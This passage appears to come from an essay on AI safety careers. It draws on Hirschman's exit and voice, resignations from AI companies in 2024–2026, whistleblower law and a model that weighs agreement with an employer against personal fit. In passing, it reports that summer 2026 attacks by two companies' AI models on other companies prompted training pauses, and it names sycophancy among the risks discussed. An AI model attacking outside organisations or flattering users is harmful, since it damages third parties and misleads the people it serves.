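When someone known for worrying about AI joins a company, others may conclude that the company is safer than they thought. Carlsmith was concerned about this, and wrote his post partly to explain how far his decision to join was an endorsement. He accepted that it partly was. He said he wouldn't see himself as obliged to defend the company's conduct, or to speak out every time he disagreed with it.

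A public statement is the obvious remedy, but it has limits. Many more people will learn where Carlsmith works than will read a long essay on his reservations. Those who did read it interpreted it differently, and one complained that the passages in bold gave a very different impression from the rest. The criticism may also benefit the company, because an organisation that hires its critics and lets them publish looks trustworthy. Outsiders can reasonably infer from this that the company is open, but they learn little about whether its models are safe.

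The remedy also depends on staff being allowed to speak. At a company without restrictions like OpenAI's old exit agreements, they can individually correct a false impression of their views. Several employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and a scientific consensus that it can be done safely. People who see their names on it are unlikely to assume that they approve of everything their employers do.

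This problem grows with a person's reputation. An unknown engineer who joins a company will change hardly anyone's opinion of it, but a respected critic who joins could reassure regulators and encourage other worried people to apply. She should count that as part of her effect on the company, even if she never praises it.

### What only foundational disagreement costs

Any dissenter may have to keep quiet, accept limits on what she publishes, or worry about how her shares affect her judgement. But a dissenter who only partly disagrees still wants to succeed at her own job. A security engineer who thinks the company should never have built its models can be pleased when she stops a theft. Most of her strain comes from the people around her, and a sympathetic manager or a different team can relieve it.

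If an employee with a foundational disagreement is right, her job is pointless or harmful, so doing it well gives her nothing to be pleased about. A kind manager can make her days more bearable but can't change this. She is the employee most likely to resemble Jameton's nurse.

She also has a stronger motive to change her beliefs. People are uncomfortable when what they do conflicts with what they think, and changing their opinion is often easier than changing jobs. The security engineer will still do the same useful work if she gradually stops objecting to the company's strategy, but the other employee will lose the one thing that might have made her leave. She may also feel better once she stops objecting, so that is poor evidence that the job is all right.

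Owning shares has a similar effect. The engineer profits from a company that she thinks should not exist, but her own work protects people. The other employee, who thinks her own job does harm, gets richer as that harm gets worse. She may also find it hard to say anything about her position that satisfies both her conscience and her employer, whereas the engineer can explain hers honestly in a sentence or two.

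Some people can live with a foundational disagreement for a limited time, for example to learn a skill they will use elsewhere. But the habits that make the job bearable, such as not thinking about its purpose, also make it easier to forget when they meant to leave.

### Whether dissent does any good

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has argued since the 1980s that a dissenting minority improves a group's thinking even when the minority is wrong. People tend to look at a problem from the majority's point of view when most others disagree with them. If only a few others disagree, people are more likely to wonder why and to consider possibilities that neither side has suggested.

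Nemeth and Julianne Kwan tested this in 1987 with strings of letters. Participants briefly saw a string containing a word in capitals, such as "DOG", and named the first word they noticed. The researchers told some of them that three out of four people had first noticed the word spelled backwards, "GOD", and told others that only one in four had. Participants then had to find as many words as they could in new strings. Those told about a majority mostly copied it by reading backwards, while those told about a minority read forwards, backwards and in mixed order, and found more words.

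In later work, Nemeth and colleagues compared sincere dissenters with people assigned to play devil's advocate. Groups with a sincere dissenter produced more original ideas. If that is also true in companies, a manager who asks someone to argue for caution at every launch meeting won't get the same benefit as one whose employees are worried and say so.

Experiments with students solving word puzzles or holding short discussions are weak evidence about decisions that a company makes over months with billions of dollars at stake. The participants had no financial interest in the answer and no reason to fear that the minority was right. Executives who have already committed to a release may defend the decision when someone dissents instead of thinking more widely. Dissent seems more likely to help early, while people are still deciding which dangers to test for.

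The dissenter may also benefit, because she hears the best arguments against her position from the people who know them best. If she still holds her view after a year of that, she has more reason to trust it than a critic who has only talked to other critics. But her disagreement mostly benefits her colleagues, while she bears most of the burden. If her manager eases that burden by inviting objections and giving her interesting work after she raises one, other people with the same doubts will notice that too.

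## Objecting from inside and resigning

An employee who can no longer accept what her organisation does can try to change it or leave. The economist Albert Hirschman called these responses voice and exit in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). He wrote mostly about customers, citizens and party members, but his theory also applies to employees and explains some of what has happened at AI companies.

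### Hirschman's theory

Hirschman distinguished exit, which is leaving a bad situation, from voice, which is any attempt to change it instead. Exit is quick and needs no argument, but managers learn from it only that something is wrong. Through voice they can learn what is wrong, but it takes effort and often fails. People tend to leave when they have good alternatives and would lose little by leaving, and to speak up when they expect someone to listen or have nowhere better to go. Loyalty, an attachment to the organisation, makes them put off leaving, which gives them more time to try to change things from inside.

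Managers take an objection more seriously if the objector might leave and would be hard to replace, but someone who can easily leave has less reason to spend months arguing. Hirschman began by asking why the Nigerian railways served their customers badly even though lorries competed for the same freight. The state covered the railways' losses, so the managers did not worry much about losing customers, and the customers who switched to lorries were the ones who would have complained most.

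He concluded that the members who care most about quality, and would object most strongly, may leave first. Suppose the ten people on a safety team each have a different level of worry about their company's strategy, from 1 to 10. After a bad decision, the three most worried resign. The team's average falls from 5.5 to 4, although nobody has changed their mind, and the next objection will have to come from someone less determined than those who left.

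Hirschman saw that leaving is harder when an organisation's failures affect everyone. Someone who stops buying a bad car no longer has to put up with it, but an official who resigns over a war still lives in the country that is fighting it. She may stay because she thinks things would be worse without her, and this reason seems stronger the worse things get. Hirschman was thinking of American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but did not resign. He wrote that their colleagues cast them as official doubters, which made their objections predictable and easy to discount. An AI safety researcher is in much the same position, since she can't escape a catastrophe by changing jobs. Hirschman thought that people in this position who leave should resign in protest and keep objecting from outside.

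Later research supports parts of Hirschman's account. Richard Freeman and James Medoff, in *What Do Unions Do?* (1984), found that unionised American workers quit less often than similar non-union workers, and argued that having a way to complain was part of the reason. Caryl Rusbult, Dan Farrell and colleagues (1988) found that employees with better job alternatives were more likely both to leave and to speak up, so the two responses are not simply substitutes. They also studied neglect, a response Hirschman had left out, in which people stay but stop trying. Ethan Burris, James Detert and Dan Chiaburu (2008) found that employees who had already begun to detach from their organisation spoke up less. A dissenter who has privately decided to leave may therefore miss the chance to object while her managers still want to keep her.

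Hirschman revised his view after the fall of East Germany. For decades, escape to the West had drained the country of people who might have opposed the regime. But in a 1993 article he argued that exit and voice strengthened each other in the autumn of 1989. So many people were leaving that those who stayed could see how widely others shared their discontent, and they began to protest.

### The departures from OpenAI

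Anthropic's founders cited concerns about governance when they left OpenAI, according to Scripps News. Dario Amodei, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on its GPT models, said in a 2024 interview with Lex Fridman that it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision, and better to take people you trust and pursue your own. This suggests that there were arguments at OpenAI before the founders left, but too little is public to say whether their disagreement was partial or foundational. They didn't object to building frontier models, since they went on to build them at Anthropic.

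Their exit gave OpenAI a competitor whose safety policy it later imitated. But it also added another company to the AI race, and OpenAI lost some of the people most likely to object to what it did next.

The second well-known group left in 2024. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, both resigned in May. Leike wrote on X that he had disagreed with the leadership about the company's core priorities for some time, until they reached a breaking point. He said his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World*, 2026). Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) attributes a complaint about putting money before safety to two key members of the team. Sutskever made no such complaint when he left, and said he was confident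 that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI.

By his own account, Leike only partly disagreed with OpenAI. He wanted it to put safety first, not to stop developing AI, and if he was right about its priorities, it needed alignment researchers even more. But he couldn't get the research done there, and within two weeks of resigning he had moved to Anthropic to continue it. OpenAI dissolved his team and set up a board committee on safety.

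### Two resignations in February 2026

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, announced her resignation in the *New York Times*, objecting to advertising in ChatGPT. Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’* quotes her argument that people tell chatbots about their medical fears, relationships and religious beliefs, and that advertising built on this record could manipulate them in ways nobody yet understands. According to Scripps News, she also thought OpenAI might already be eroding its principles to keep people using the product, which can make them more dependent on it. Neither report describes any objection she made inside the company before resigning.

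She had joined OpenAI to help it anticipate the problems its technology would create, and she wrote that it seemed to have stopped asking the questions she had joined to help answer. If that was true, her job had lost most of its purpose, which would make her disagreement foundational rather than partial, even though advertising is a business tactic. Sam Altman had publicly defended the advertising the week before, arguing that it would pay for free access. Neither report mentions any change in OpenAI's plans after she left.

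Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's research on safeguards. In his letter to colleagues, published in Sharma (2026), *Why I Left Anthropic*, he wrote that the world is in peril from a series of interconnected crises. He also wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, in himself, in society and at Anthropic, where he said people constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. Before resigning, he had raised his concerns inside the company in two documents, which a confidentiality agreement prevented him from publishing. He was also proud of his work to make the company more transparent internally.

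Sharma didn't say in the letter whether his job was still worth doing. He thanked his colleagues and wrote that he had achieved what he wanted at Anthropic and hoped to study poetry. This is too little to classify his disagreement, and some press reports made his complaint sound more definite than it was. Semafor reported that he had cited concerns about bioterrorism, and Global News listed bioterrorism and "sycophancy" (a model's tendency to flatter its users) among the crises he feared. In the letter, he listed both among the problems he was glad to have worked on.

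### Petitions and open letters

Employees can also object together. In 2018 Google staff discovered that the company was helping the American military analyse drone footage under a contract called Project Maven. According to AI Now Institute's *The Great Google Revolt*, an engineer named Liz Fong-Jones drew attention to the contract in an internal blog post, and many engineers feared that the military would use the technology to choose targets for killing. Thousands signed a letter of protest and about a dozen people resigned. Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out work on weapons, a rule it kept until February 2025.

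Another attempt at Google failed in 2026, when Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, tried to stop the company from selling AI to the military without binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) describes the attempt in unusual detail. Turner reasoned that Google's leaders would not care if a hundred ordinary engineers quit, but might listen if ten people who were hard to replace were ready to leave. He therefore concentrated on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who in 2018 had signed a pledge never to support killer robots.

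Turner posted messages in an internal discussion channel, then privately approached colleagues who had reacted warmly. He and a few friends collected about 250 signatures on a petition to Dean within a day or two. Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, which the Pentagon was punishing for refusing similar terms. Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language and ways to enforce it, and sent it to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, who passed it to policy staff. Senior managers told Turner Google wouldn't sign. Google signed about two months after the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic, and Turner resigned.

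According to NDTV, Google says it still opposes using AI for domestic mass surveillance, or in autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Turner replies that these commitments don't bind the company. He said he could not in good conscience stay, but did not claim that the deal made his alignment research useless. His disagreement was therefore foundational on moral grounds, though someone who judged the job only by its results might have considered it partial.

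René Mayrhofer, a director responsible for Android security, also left Google, resigning over the military contracts in a letter that gave TechRadar's *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass* its title. Dean left in August, although nobody has publicly said that the contract was the reason. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) notes that Google has absorbed past departures and quotes an internal call to "accelerate all this work".

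The largest collective effort so far is the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 1,300 people from across the frontier companies signed it, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. The 2024 letter asking for a right to warn the public had 13 signatories. The 2026 signatories asked only for American support for an international effort to develop the tools to slow down, not for an immediate pause. People who disagree about whether to slow down now can all sign such a request, which helps to explain why so many did and why the wording is vague.

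Nolan connects the letter and the concern behind it with the training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic that summer. Attacks by the two companies' models on other companies were reason enough for the pauses, so it is hard to give the letter much credit for them. OpenAI also began training a considerably more powerful model on 28 August. In September the heads of both companies called for a coordinated slowdown, which is close to what the signatories wanted. But the letter needed the support of President Trump's government, and he dismissed the idea.

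### Jacob Coxon and the colleagues who stayed

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked on pretraining (the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data), announced on 8 September 2026 that he had left Anthropic. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly. He said that staff at OpenAI hadn't absorbed how much was at stake, while staff at Anthropic had, but believed they had to develop advanced AI first because nobody else would act responsibly. Hirschman's theory predicts roughly this difference if the people most worried about safety left OpenAI for Anthropic, though this is only one man's impression.

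He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he worried about what would come next: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He had been there for four months and left two months before he would have received any shares. None of the interviews and reports describes him objecting internally before he resigned, though four months gave him little time to do so.

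In a post quoted by the blogger paddo (2026) in *I Agree With Jacob*, he said that the solution might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. This disagreement was fundamental because his job was to improve those capabilities, and if he was right, doing it well made the problem worse.

Several of Coxon's colleagues publicly agreed with him and stayed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic is trying its best but does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Nolan reports that Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned and that researchers have no reliable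 way to align these systems.

Stanciuc thinks Coxon and Hubinger decided differently because one accepts and the other rejects the argument that a worried company can't stop, since a less worried one would take its place. That explains part of the difference, but they also had different jobs. If both are right about the danger, the world needs fewer people making models more capable and more people trying to align them. Hubinger can therefore share nearly all of Coxon's fears and still disagree with Anthropic only in part.

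The post had 169 million views within five days, according to paddo, compared with about 6 million for Leike's resignation and 1 million for Sharma's. Paddo thinks the difference came from the colleagues' replies, in which the company's own experts confirmed one person's accusation. Hirschman saw something similar in East Germany, where people leaving and people protesting reinforced each other. But other explanations are possible, because attacks by AI models that summer had already alarmed the public, and the *Wall Street Journal* published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his posts appeared.

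Forlini (2026) complained in Fortune that Coxon had not said what people were supposed to do. Coxon had said something about what governments and researchers should do, but less about what readers who don't work in AI could do. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes him suggesting that other researchers take "this moment to call for different conditions", which amounts to objecting from inside while threatening to resign. By November he had concluded that only political action would now slow the companies down. AFP's French report *“Dingue” de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026) describes him speaking to protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. He was planning to join a nonprofit, perhaps to do forecasting, because he thought there was too little time left for safety research.

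Zarkesh (2026), another former Anthropic employee, waited longer to explain why he left. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, he says he joined in October 2024, came to lead a team that built research infrastructure, and left about three months before writing. He left partly because he was no longer confident that Anthropic's existence made the world better off. He thinks most of his former colleagues are sincere, and that their sincerity is part of the problem. If they believe Anthropic will do more good than its competitors, keeping it ahead seems altruistic, and so does giving up a safety principle that would slow it down. He was disturbed by how strong the case had to be before the company would risk falling behind.

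His letter describes a foundational doubt more than a settled disagreement, because he lost confidence that Anthropic does good without concluding that it does harm. The doubt grew after he left, during hundreds of conversations with people at other companies, in AI safety and in the media. He takes this as a sign that Anthropic is hard to see clearly from inside. He may be right, but the people he talked to were also a selected group.

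### What the law protects

Legal protection for an employee who reports a risk depends on where she works, what she reports and whom she tells. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers a limited group of staff. It protects them when they tell, for example, the state attorney general or a manager with authority over them that the company is breaking the law or creating a catastrophic risk that poses a specific and substantial danger. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. If the employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to report inside the company and tell anyone who uses it what they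 are doing about the problem.

Congress had not passed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act by early November, but federal law already protects employees of listed companies who report what they reasonably believe is fraud against shareholders. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November. According to NDTV, warnings took up 94 of the 335 pages in its prospectus and included one about an existential threat from AI. An employee who thinks the company is hiding a danger from its investors may therefore have better legal protection than one who thinks it is openly taking an unacceptable risk.

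Whistleblowers have somewhat more protection in Europe. The European Union's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of its AI Act since August 2026. In Britain, where DeepMind has its headquarters, the law can protect a worker who discloses a likely danger to someone's health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law. The conditions are stricter for telling a journalist than for telling the employer or a regulator. An employee should ask a lawyer which of these laws applies to her before she sends anything, because the answer may depend on who receives the report first.

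### Whether companies change

Employees have changed AI companies both by objecting from inside and by resigning, but mostly on matters where the companies had little to lose. OpenAI gave up its exit agreements within days of the first press report about them. Project Maven was a small contract by Google's standards, and the rule Google adopted in response to employee protest lasted less than seven years. Employees who have asked a company to give up a large contract or its competitive position have mostly failed.

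It is hard to tell what Coxon's resignation achieved. Amodei published his call to slow down four days later, and told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, according to paddo. But he may have written the essay earlier, and the July letter and the summer's attacks also added pressure for a slowdown. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, reports that public attention to AI risk surged after the post and that the chief executives' statements increased it further. Senator Bernie Sanders said he agreed with Coxon and would soon propose a pause on AI development (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development*, 2026), although paddo says he was already drafting the bill. Ten weeks later, Anthropic was worth about $1.27 trillion at the end of its first day on the stock market.

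Amodei thinks companies respond to people who go elsewhere and say why. He asks recruits who join Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. In a blog post quoted in Sukheja's *Anthropic CEO says he asks new hires to tell rival companies*, he says that "almost without fail", a few such messages make the other company much more interested in that practice. This fits Hirschman's theory, because managers learn what to fix when people explain their exit. But Amodei has a stake in the claim, and a company can become interested in a practice without adopting it. The method also works best for practices that a competitor can easily copy. It is unlikely to persuade a company to stop training larger models when its main competitor is also training them.

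The evidence about staying is worse, because most of it is hidden. Managers have little reason to announce that an engineer talked them out of a bad launch, and the engineer usually can't because of confidentiality rules. Suppose 100 employees object. Forty get part of what they want and stay, fifty get nothing and either keep quiet or leave without a fuss, and ten get nothing and resign publicly. Objecting has worked for 40% of them, but an outsider who knows only the public cases will think it never works.

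Public resignations are also a small share of departures. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees when it prepared its listing, up from about 1,000 in November 2024. If even 5% leave in a year, that is more than 200 people, but at most five published serious doubts about the company in 2026. Others left around the same time as Sharma for ordinary reasons. According to VKTR's *A World in Peril*, two researchers wanted to start something new, and a former safety researcher moved to OpenAI. People who have savings, write well or have a dramatic story are more likely to explain themselves in public, and reporters are more likely to quote them. Although their letters are good evidence of what troubled a few thoughtful people, they are a poor guide to how common such concerns are among staff.

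Being hard to replace does seem to help, as Turner assumed. It didn't win him the argument at Google, but managers have a reason to act on a threat to leave only if they want the person to stay. A junior engineer can expect little from resigning on her own, and might achieve more as one of several signatories.

### Conditions for leaving

Hirschman's account of the official who stays to prevent something worse suggests a precaution. Before she starts, or at least before the next crisis, an employee can write down what would make her leave. She will then have a standard she set when she had less reason to excuse the company.

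A usable condition describes an event that the employee could observe and that two honest people would agree had happened. It also specifies what she will do and by when. Most conditions people set for themselves are vaguer.

| As people tend to put it | A version she could use |
| --- | --- |
| "I'd leave if they stopped taking safety seriously" | My team gets less than half the computing power it was promised for two quarters in a row |
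| "I'd leave if they broke their promises" | The company releases a model that fails a test in the version of its policy I saved when I joined |
| "I'd leave if they moved me to product work" | Product work takes up more than half of my time for three months |

The company can change its policy, so it could comply with the current version without keeping the promises that persuaded her to join. The saved copy lets her check what it originally promised.

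An employee can decide in advance when she would object and, if nothing changes, resign. For example, a tester who joins a frontier company because she expects its managers to hold back models that fail her tests might write: "If they release a model that failed one of my tests, without a fix that I have checked, I will tell my manager within a week what would need to change. If it hasn't changed after 30 days, I will resign." This gives the company a chance to respond and makes her objection more credible, provided she means it. She should give a copy to a friend outside the company who will ask her about it, and keep enough savings to be able to resign.

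People often fail to act on such plans. In *Procrastination and Obedience* (1991), the economist George Akerlof showed how someone can keep postponing an action that she sincerely intends to take. Suppose leaving has a cost $c$, and that a cost she has to bear today seems larger by a fraction $\delta$ than the same cost next week. If each extra week at the company does harm $h$, she will wait whenever

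$$\delta c > h.$$

Suppose resigning would cost an employee 40 units, a cost feels 10% larger when it is immediate, and she does 1 unit of harm each week she stays. Leaving today feels like 44 units and leaving next week like 41, so she decides to leave next week. When next week comes, she makes the same comparison and waits again. After a year she has done 52 units of harm to avoid a cost of 40, without ever deciding to stay that long. Setting a fixed date to leave helps because waiting past it would mean breaking a promise.

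Her condition for resigning can also fail because a company rarely crosses a line in one step. It may drop one test because the test was unreliable, then shorten another to meet a deadline, and each change looks reasonable compared with the one before. Colleagues will have plausible explanations, some of them true. She may also have become more senior since she wrote the condition, so she has more to lose and more reason to think the company needs her. Anthropic's leaders faced a similar problem when their written promise to pause became difficult to keep, and they concluded that making it had been a mistake.

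Sometimes that conclusion is correct. Someone who has never worked at the company may write a condition that turns out to measure the wrong thing, and she shouldn't resign over a test that everyone, including the company's critics, now considers worthless. One compromise is to make leaving the default. When the event happens, she leaves by the date unless she writes down what she has learned since setting the condition and two people she named in advance, at least one of them outside the company, agree that it justifies staying.

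Jeff Dean's pledge shows the difficulty with a vague condition for resigning. In 2018 he promised not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, but he didn't specify whether working on a general model that an army might use counts as support. Turner thought that staying at Google after it signed its contract was inconsistent with the pledge, and later praised Dean for honouring it by leaving. But Dean could have thought he was keeping his word throughout, and an outsider can't tell whether he left because of the pledge.

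Some experimental evidence supports making plans specific. Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran (2006) pooled 94 tests of plans in the form "if this happens, I will do that", and found that people who made them were considerably more likely to achieve their goals than people who had only the intention. Many of these goals were modest, such as exercising or attending a medical check-up. Resigning is a much greater sacrifice, and people may no longer agree with their plan when the time comes to act on it.

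## Weighing agreement against day-to-day fit

A candidate may have one offer from an organisation whose plan she believes in and another for work she would be much better at. She can set a minimum level of agreement and refuse any job that falls below it, however well the rest of the job suits her. Or she can accept more disagreement for a job she would be very good at.

### Minimums and trade-offs

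Decision researchers call a rule compensatory if an option's strengths can make up for its weaknesses, and noncompensatory if they can't. Under the usual compensatory rule, the chooser scores each feature of an option, multiplies each score by the feature's importance and adds up the results. Under satisficing, a noncompensatory rule that Herbert Simon described in 1955, the chooser sets a minimum for every feature and takes the first option that meets them all.

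In *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (1986), Payne, Bettman and Johnson used a computer simulation to compare ten decision rules on thousands of generated choices. Each choice had two, five or eight options, with two, five or eight features each. They scored accuracy from 0, for a rule that did no better than picking at random, to 1, for a rule that always found the option with the highest weighted total. They also counted the mental steps each rule needed, such as reading a score or comparing two scores.

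| Rule | Accuracy when some options may be worse than another in every way | Accuracy when none is | Steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weigh every feature of every option | 1 | 1 | 160 |
| Use minimums to cut the list to three or fewer, then weigh those | 0.79–0.84 | 0.66–0.69 | 102–106 |
| Take whichever is best on the most important feature | 0.69–0.90 | 0.67–0.90 | 60 |
| Take the first option that passes every minimum | 0.31–0.32 | 0.03–0.07 | 49–61 |

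The rule in the last row resembles accepting the first AI safety job whose strategy seems acceptable. It helps a little when some jobs are plainly worse than others. But each of a candidate's final few offers usually has some advantage over the rest, and the rule was almost useless in choices like that. Using minimums to shorten the list and then weighing the remaining options did much better than this rule, and took about a third fewer steps than weighing everything. Johnson and Payne (1985), in *Effort and Accuracy in Choice*, had run a similar simulation with gambles and concluded that no single shortcut works well everywhere.

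Deadlines change which method of choosing works best. When Payne and his co-authors allowed only 50 steps, the accuracy of full weighing fell to between 0.12 and 0.28, because time ran out before the program had looked at every option. Eliminating options that missed a minimum, starting with the most important feature, still scored between 0.48 and 0.65. A candidate with three offers and a Friday deadline would probably do better to ask all three employers the same two questions than to investigate one thoroughly.

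The simulation can't show whether people should require a minimum level of agreement with an organisation's strategy, because it defines the best option as the one with the highest weighted total. It also scored every feature between 0 and 1,000, so no option could do harm. It therefore never included the kind of choice faced by someone who thinks a job might contribute to a catastrophe.

People looking for work do set minimums for what they will accept. *The Role of Pay and Market Pay Variability in Job Application Decisions* found that when people decide whether to apply for an interview, they often don't let a job's strengths make up for its weaknesses. In *Job choice decisions*, Ronda, Abril and Valor (2020) asked 571 people to choose among hypothetical jobs and found that salary, flexibility and ethics worked as cut-off points. *When Money Doesn't Matter* (2026) describes a similar experiment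 with 798 American professionals. They turned down jobs that were bad enough on recognition, leadership or fairness more than 90% of the time, even at the highest salary on offer. When the problem was heavy demands or an unclear role, higher pay could win over more than half of them. None of these studies covered agreement with an employer's strategy, and they describe how people choose, which may not be how they should choose.

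Osborn (1988), in *A noncompensatory model of organizational choice*, followed graduating students through their job search. Once students had ruled out employers that fell below a minimum on some feature, that feature seemed to matter less in their final choice, because the remaining employers were all acceptable in that respect. A candidate who applies only to organisations whose strategy she agrees with will therefore find that fit decides between them, and she could wrongly conclude that she doesn't care much about strategy.

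### An illustrative model

A simple formula shows when each approach is sound. It is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the quantities in it.

$$\text{value} = F \times [\,qA + (1-q)B\,] - C$$

$F$ is the candidate's personal fit. Her credence $q$ is the probability she gives to the organisation being right on the disputed point. $A$ is the value of a typical person's work in the job if the organisation is right, and $B$ is its value if the organisation is wrong. $C$ is the burden of dissent, such as exhaustion and having to keep quiet. The disagreement is partial if $B$ is above zero and foundational otherwise.

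Suppose a candidate has job offers from a nonprofit that tests models and from a frontier company. She mostly agrees with the nonprofit's strategy but would be below average at the work. She thinks the company's strategy is more likely wrong than right, but she would be excellent at the job.

| | F | q | A | B | C | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Offer 1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 6.44 |
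| Offer 2 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 15 | 2 | 1 | 7.64 |
| Offer 2, if the job does harm when the company is wrong | 1.2 | 0.4 | 15 | −8 | 1 | 0.44 |

Offer 2 in its original form is better, even though she rejects the company's strategy. If she had insisted on at least a 50% chance that her employer was right, she would have turned down the more valuable job. But when $B$ is −8, offer 2 loses almost all of its value, although she agrees with the company just as much.

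Offer 2 beats offer 1 if $q$ is above about 0.32 when $B$ is 2, or above about 0.62 when $B$ is −8. If $B$ is −8 and $q$ is below about 0.35, the expression in brackets is negative, so better performance does more harm. At a $q$ of 0.3, for example, her work would do 1.32 units of harm, while someone with an $F$ of 0.7 would do 0.77.

The model therefore supports trading agreement against fit, within limits, when the disagreement is partial. If she would be hopeless at a job, $F$ is close to zero, and believing in the organisation won't make her work useful. So she needs a minimum for fit as well as for agreement.

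When the disagreement is foundational, she could still do the calculation, and it would sometimes show that the job is worth taking. If she were 90% sure the company was right, the harmful version of offer 2 would be worth more than 14 units, but a rule of refusing every job with a negative $B$ would make her turn it down. She might adopt the rule anyway, because the calculation depends on her being honest about $q$ and she may not trust herself to be.

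### What the model leaves out

If she has a moral objection to a job regardless of its results, no value of $A$ or $F$ can outweigh that objection, so she should rule the job out before calculating anything.

People also deceive themselves about $q$. In the harmful version of offer 2, raising $q$ by ten percentage points adds 2.76 to the value. She would have to talk herself up from 40% to 62% to make the offer better than the nonprofit's, and a pleasant team and a large salary could lead her to do that. She can check herself by asking whether she would still choose offer 2 if $q$ were 20 points lower. To pass this check, she would need to start above about 82% in the harmful version, while 52% would be enough in the original version.

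The formula treats $F$ as independent of $q$, but disagreement can make people work less, as it did in the experiment with rival election campaigns. The original offer 2 is better than offer 1 only if $F$ is above about 1.03, so a 14% drop in her performance would reverse the ranking. Someone who expects to be excellent at a job should ask whether she was equally good the last time she doubted the point of her work.

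If she disagrees with the organisation on several points, a single $q$ is too simple. She can still use the formula if she takes $B$ as the job's value when she is right on every point, $q$ as the chance that she is wrong on at least one, and $A$ as the job's average value in those cases.

### How much agreement different jobs need

In the model, a change in $q$ changes a job's value in proportion to $F \times (A - B)$. That product is 2.8 for offer 1, 15.6 for offer 2 and 27.6 for the harmful version of offer 2, so being wrong about the organisation matters roughly ten times as much for the harmful version as for offer 1. Agreement matters little when a job would be worth about the same whoever is right.

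| Kind of work | A job that needs little agreement | A job that needs a lot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engineering | Protecting models from theft | Making training runs larger |
| Operations | Getting a safety team the equipment and staff it needs | Finding offices and staff for the company's expansion |
| Policy | Working out how inspectors could check compliance with a treaty | Lobbying on the company's behalf |
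| Communications | Publishing test results accurately | Persuading the public that the company's plan is safe |
| Leadership | Running the security team | Deciding which models to build |

Engineers have the widest range, because one engineer may be reducing a danger that a colleague is creating.

Agreement with an organisation's strategy matters for operations staff too, even though tasks such as payroll are much the same everywhere. Their work supports everything the organisation does, so its value depends on whether the organisation as a whole does good. 80,000 Hours recommends avoiding operations, business and communications jobs at a frontier company unless you trust its leadership enough to feel very good about helping it succeed. It makes an exception for some jobs, such as those that improve a safety team's coordination with the rest of the company.

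80,000 Hours thinks policy staff at frontier companies often do useful work, but they also help a company shape the rules for itself and its competitors. Someone who disagrees with the company's strategy needs to know whether she would be developing policy options or arguing for a position someone else has chosen. Communications staff more often do the latter, and they have to do it in public.

Leaders need to agree with an organisation's strategy more than other staff do, because they have to recruit people to it and answer their doubts. If a leader rightly believes the strategy is harmful but can't change it, she spreads the harm by persuading others to help carry it out. The exception is a leader with enough authority to change the strategy, whose disagreement could be very valuable.

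### Career stage and alternatives

Early in a career, a person's work usually achieves less and she has longer to use what she learns. 80,000 Hours therefore thinks that skills, connections and credentials can matter more than immediate results at that stage. These would be a separate term in the model, because an engineer learns to run large experiments whether or not her employer's strategy is right. If a year of learning is worth 3 extra units at the frontier company and nothing extra at the nonprofit, the original offer 2 rises to 10.64. The harmful version rises only to 3.44, still well below offer 1.

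80,000 Hours doesn't rule out taking a somewhat harmful job to do more good later, but it is wary of the argument because people can use it to justify unethical behaviour. It usually recommends looking for the same experience elsewhere, for example at companies that build AI products without advancing the frontier. It also counts character as something a job develops, so a job can build a young researcher's skills but weaken her character if she learns to stop asking what her work is for.

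An experienced person has less to learn and contributes more, so the difference between $A$ and $B$ is larger for her. She should generally be stricter about agreement than she was at 23. She is also more likely to have savings and other offers, which make it easier to be strict.

A job can do good and still be the wrong choice if a better one is available. The harmful version of offer 2 is worth slightly more than nothing, but taking it would mean giving up the nonprofit job, which is worth 6.44. If she had no other offer, she should compare it with what she could expect from a few more months of searching. Government institutes, nonprofits and university groups now employ people to do similar work, so she has more places to look than she once would have. Someone with many such options can reasonably set high minimums, while someone with few may have to accept more disagreement. A person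 with few options will also find it hard to leave, so she should be especially careful about foundational disagreement.

### Whether employers should hire for agreement

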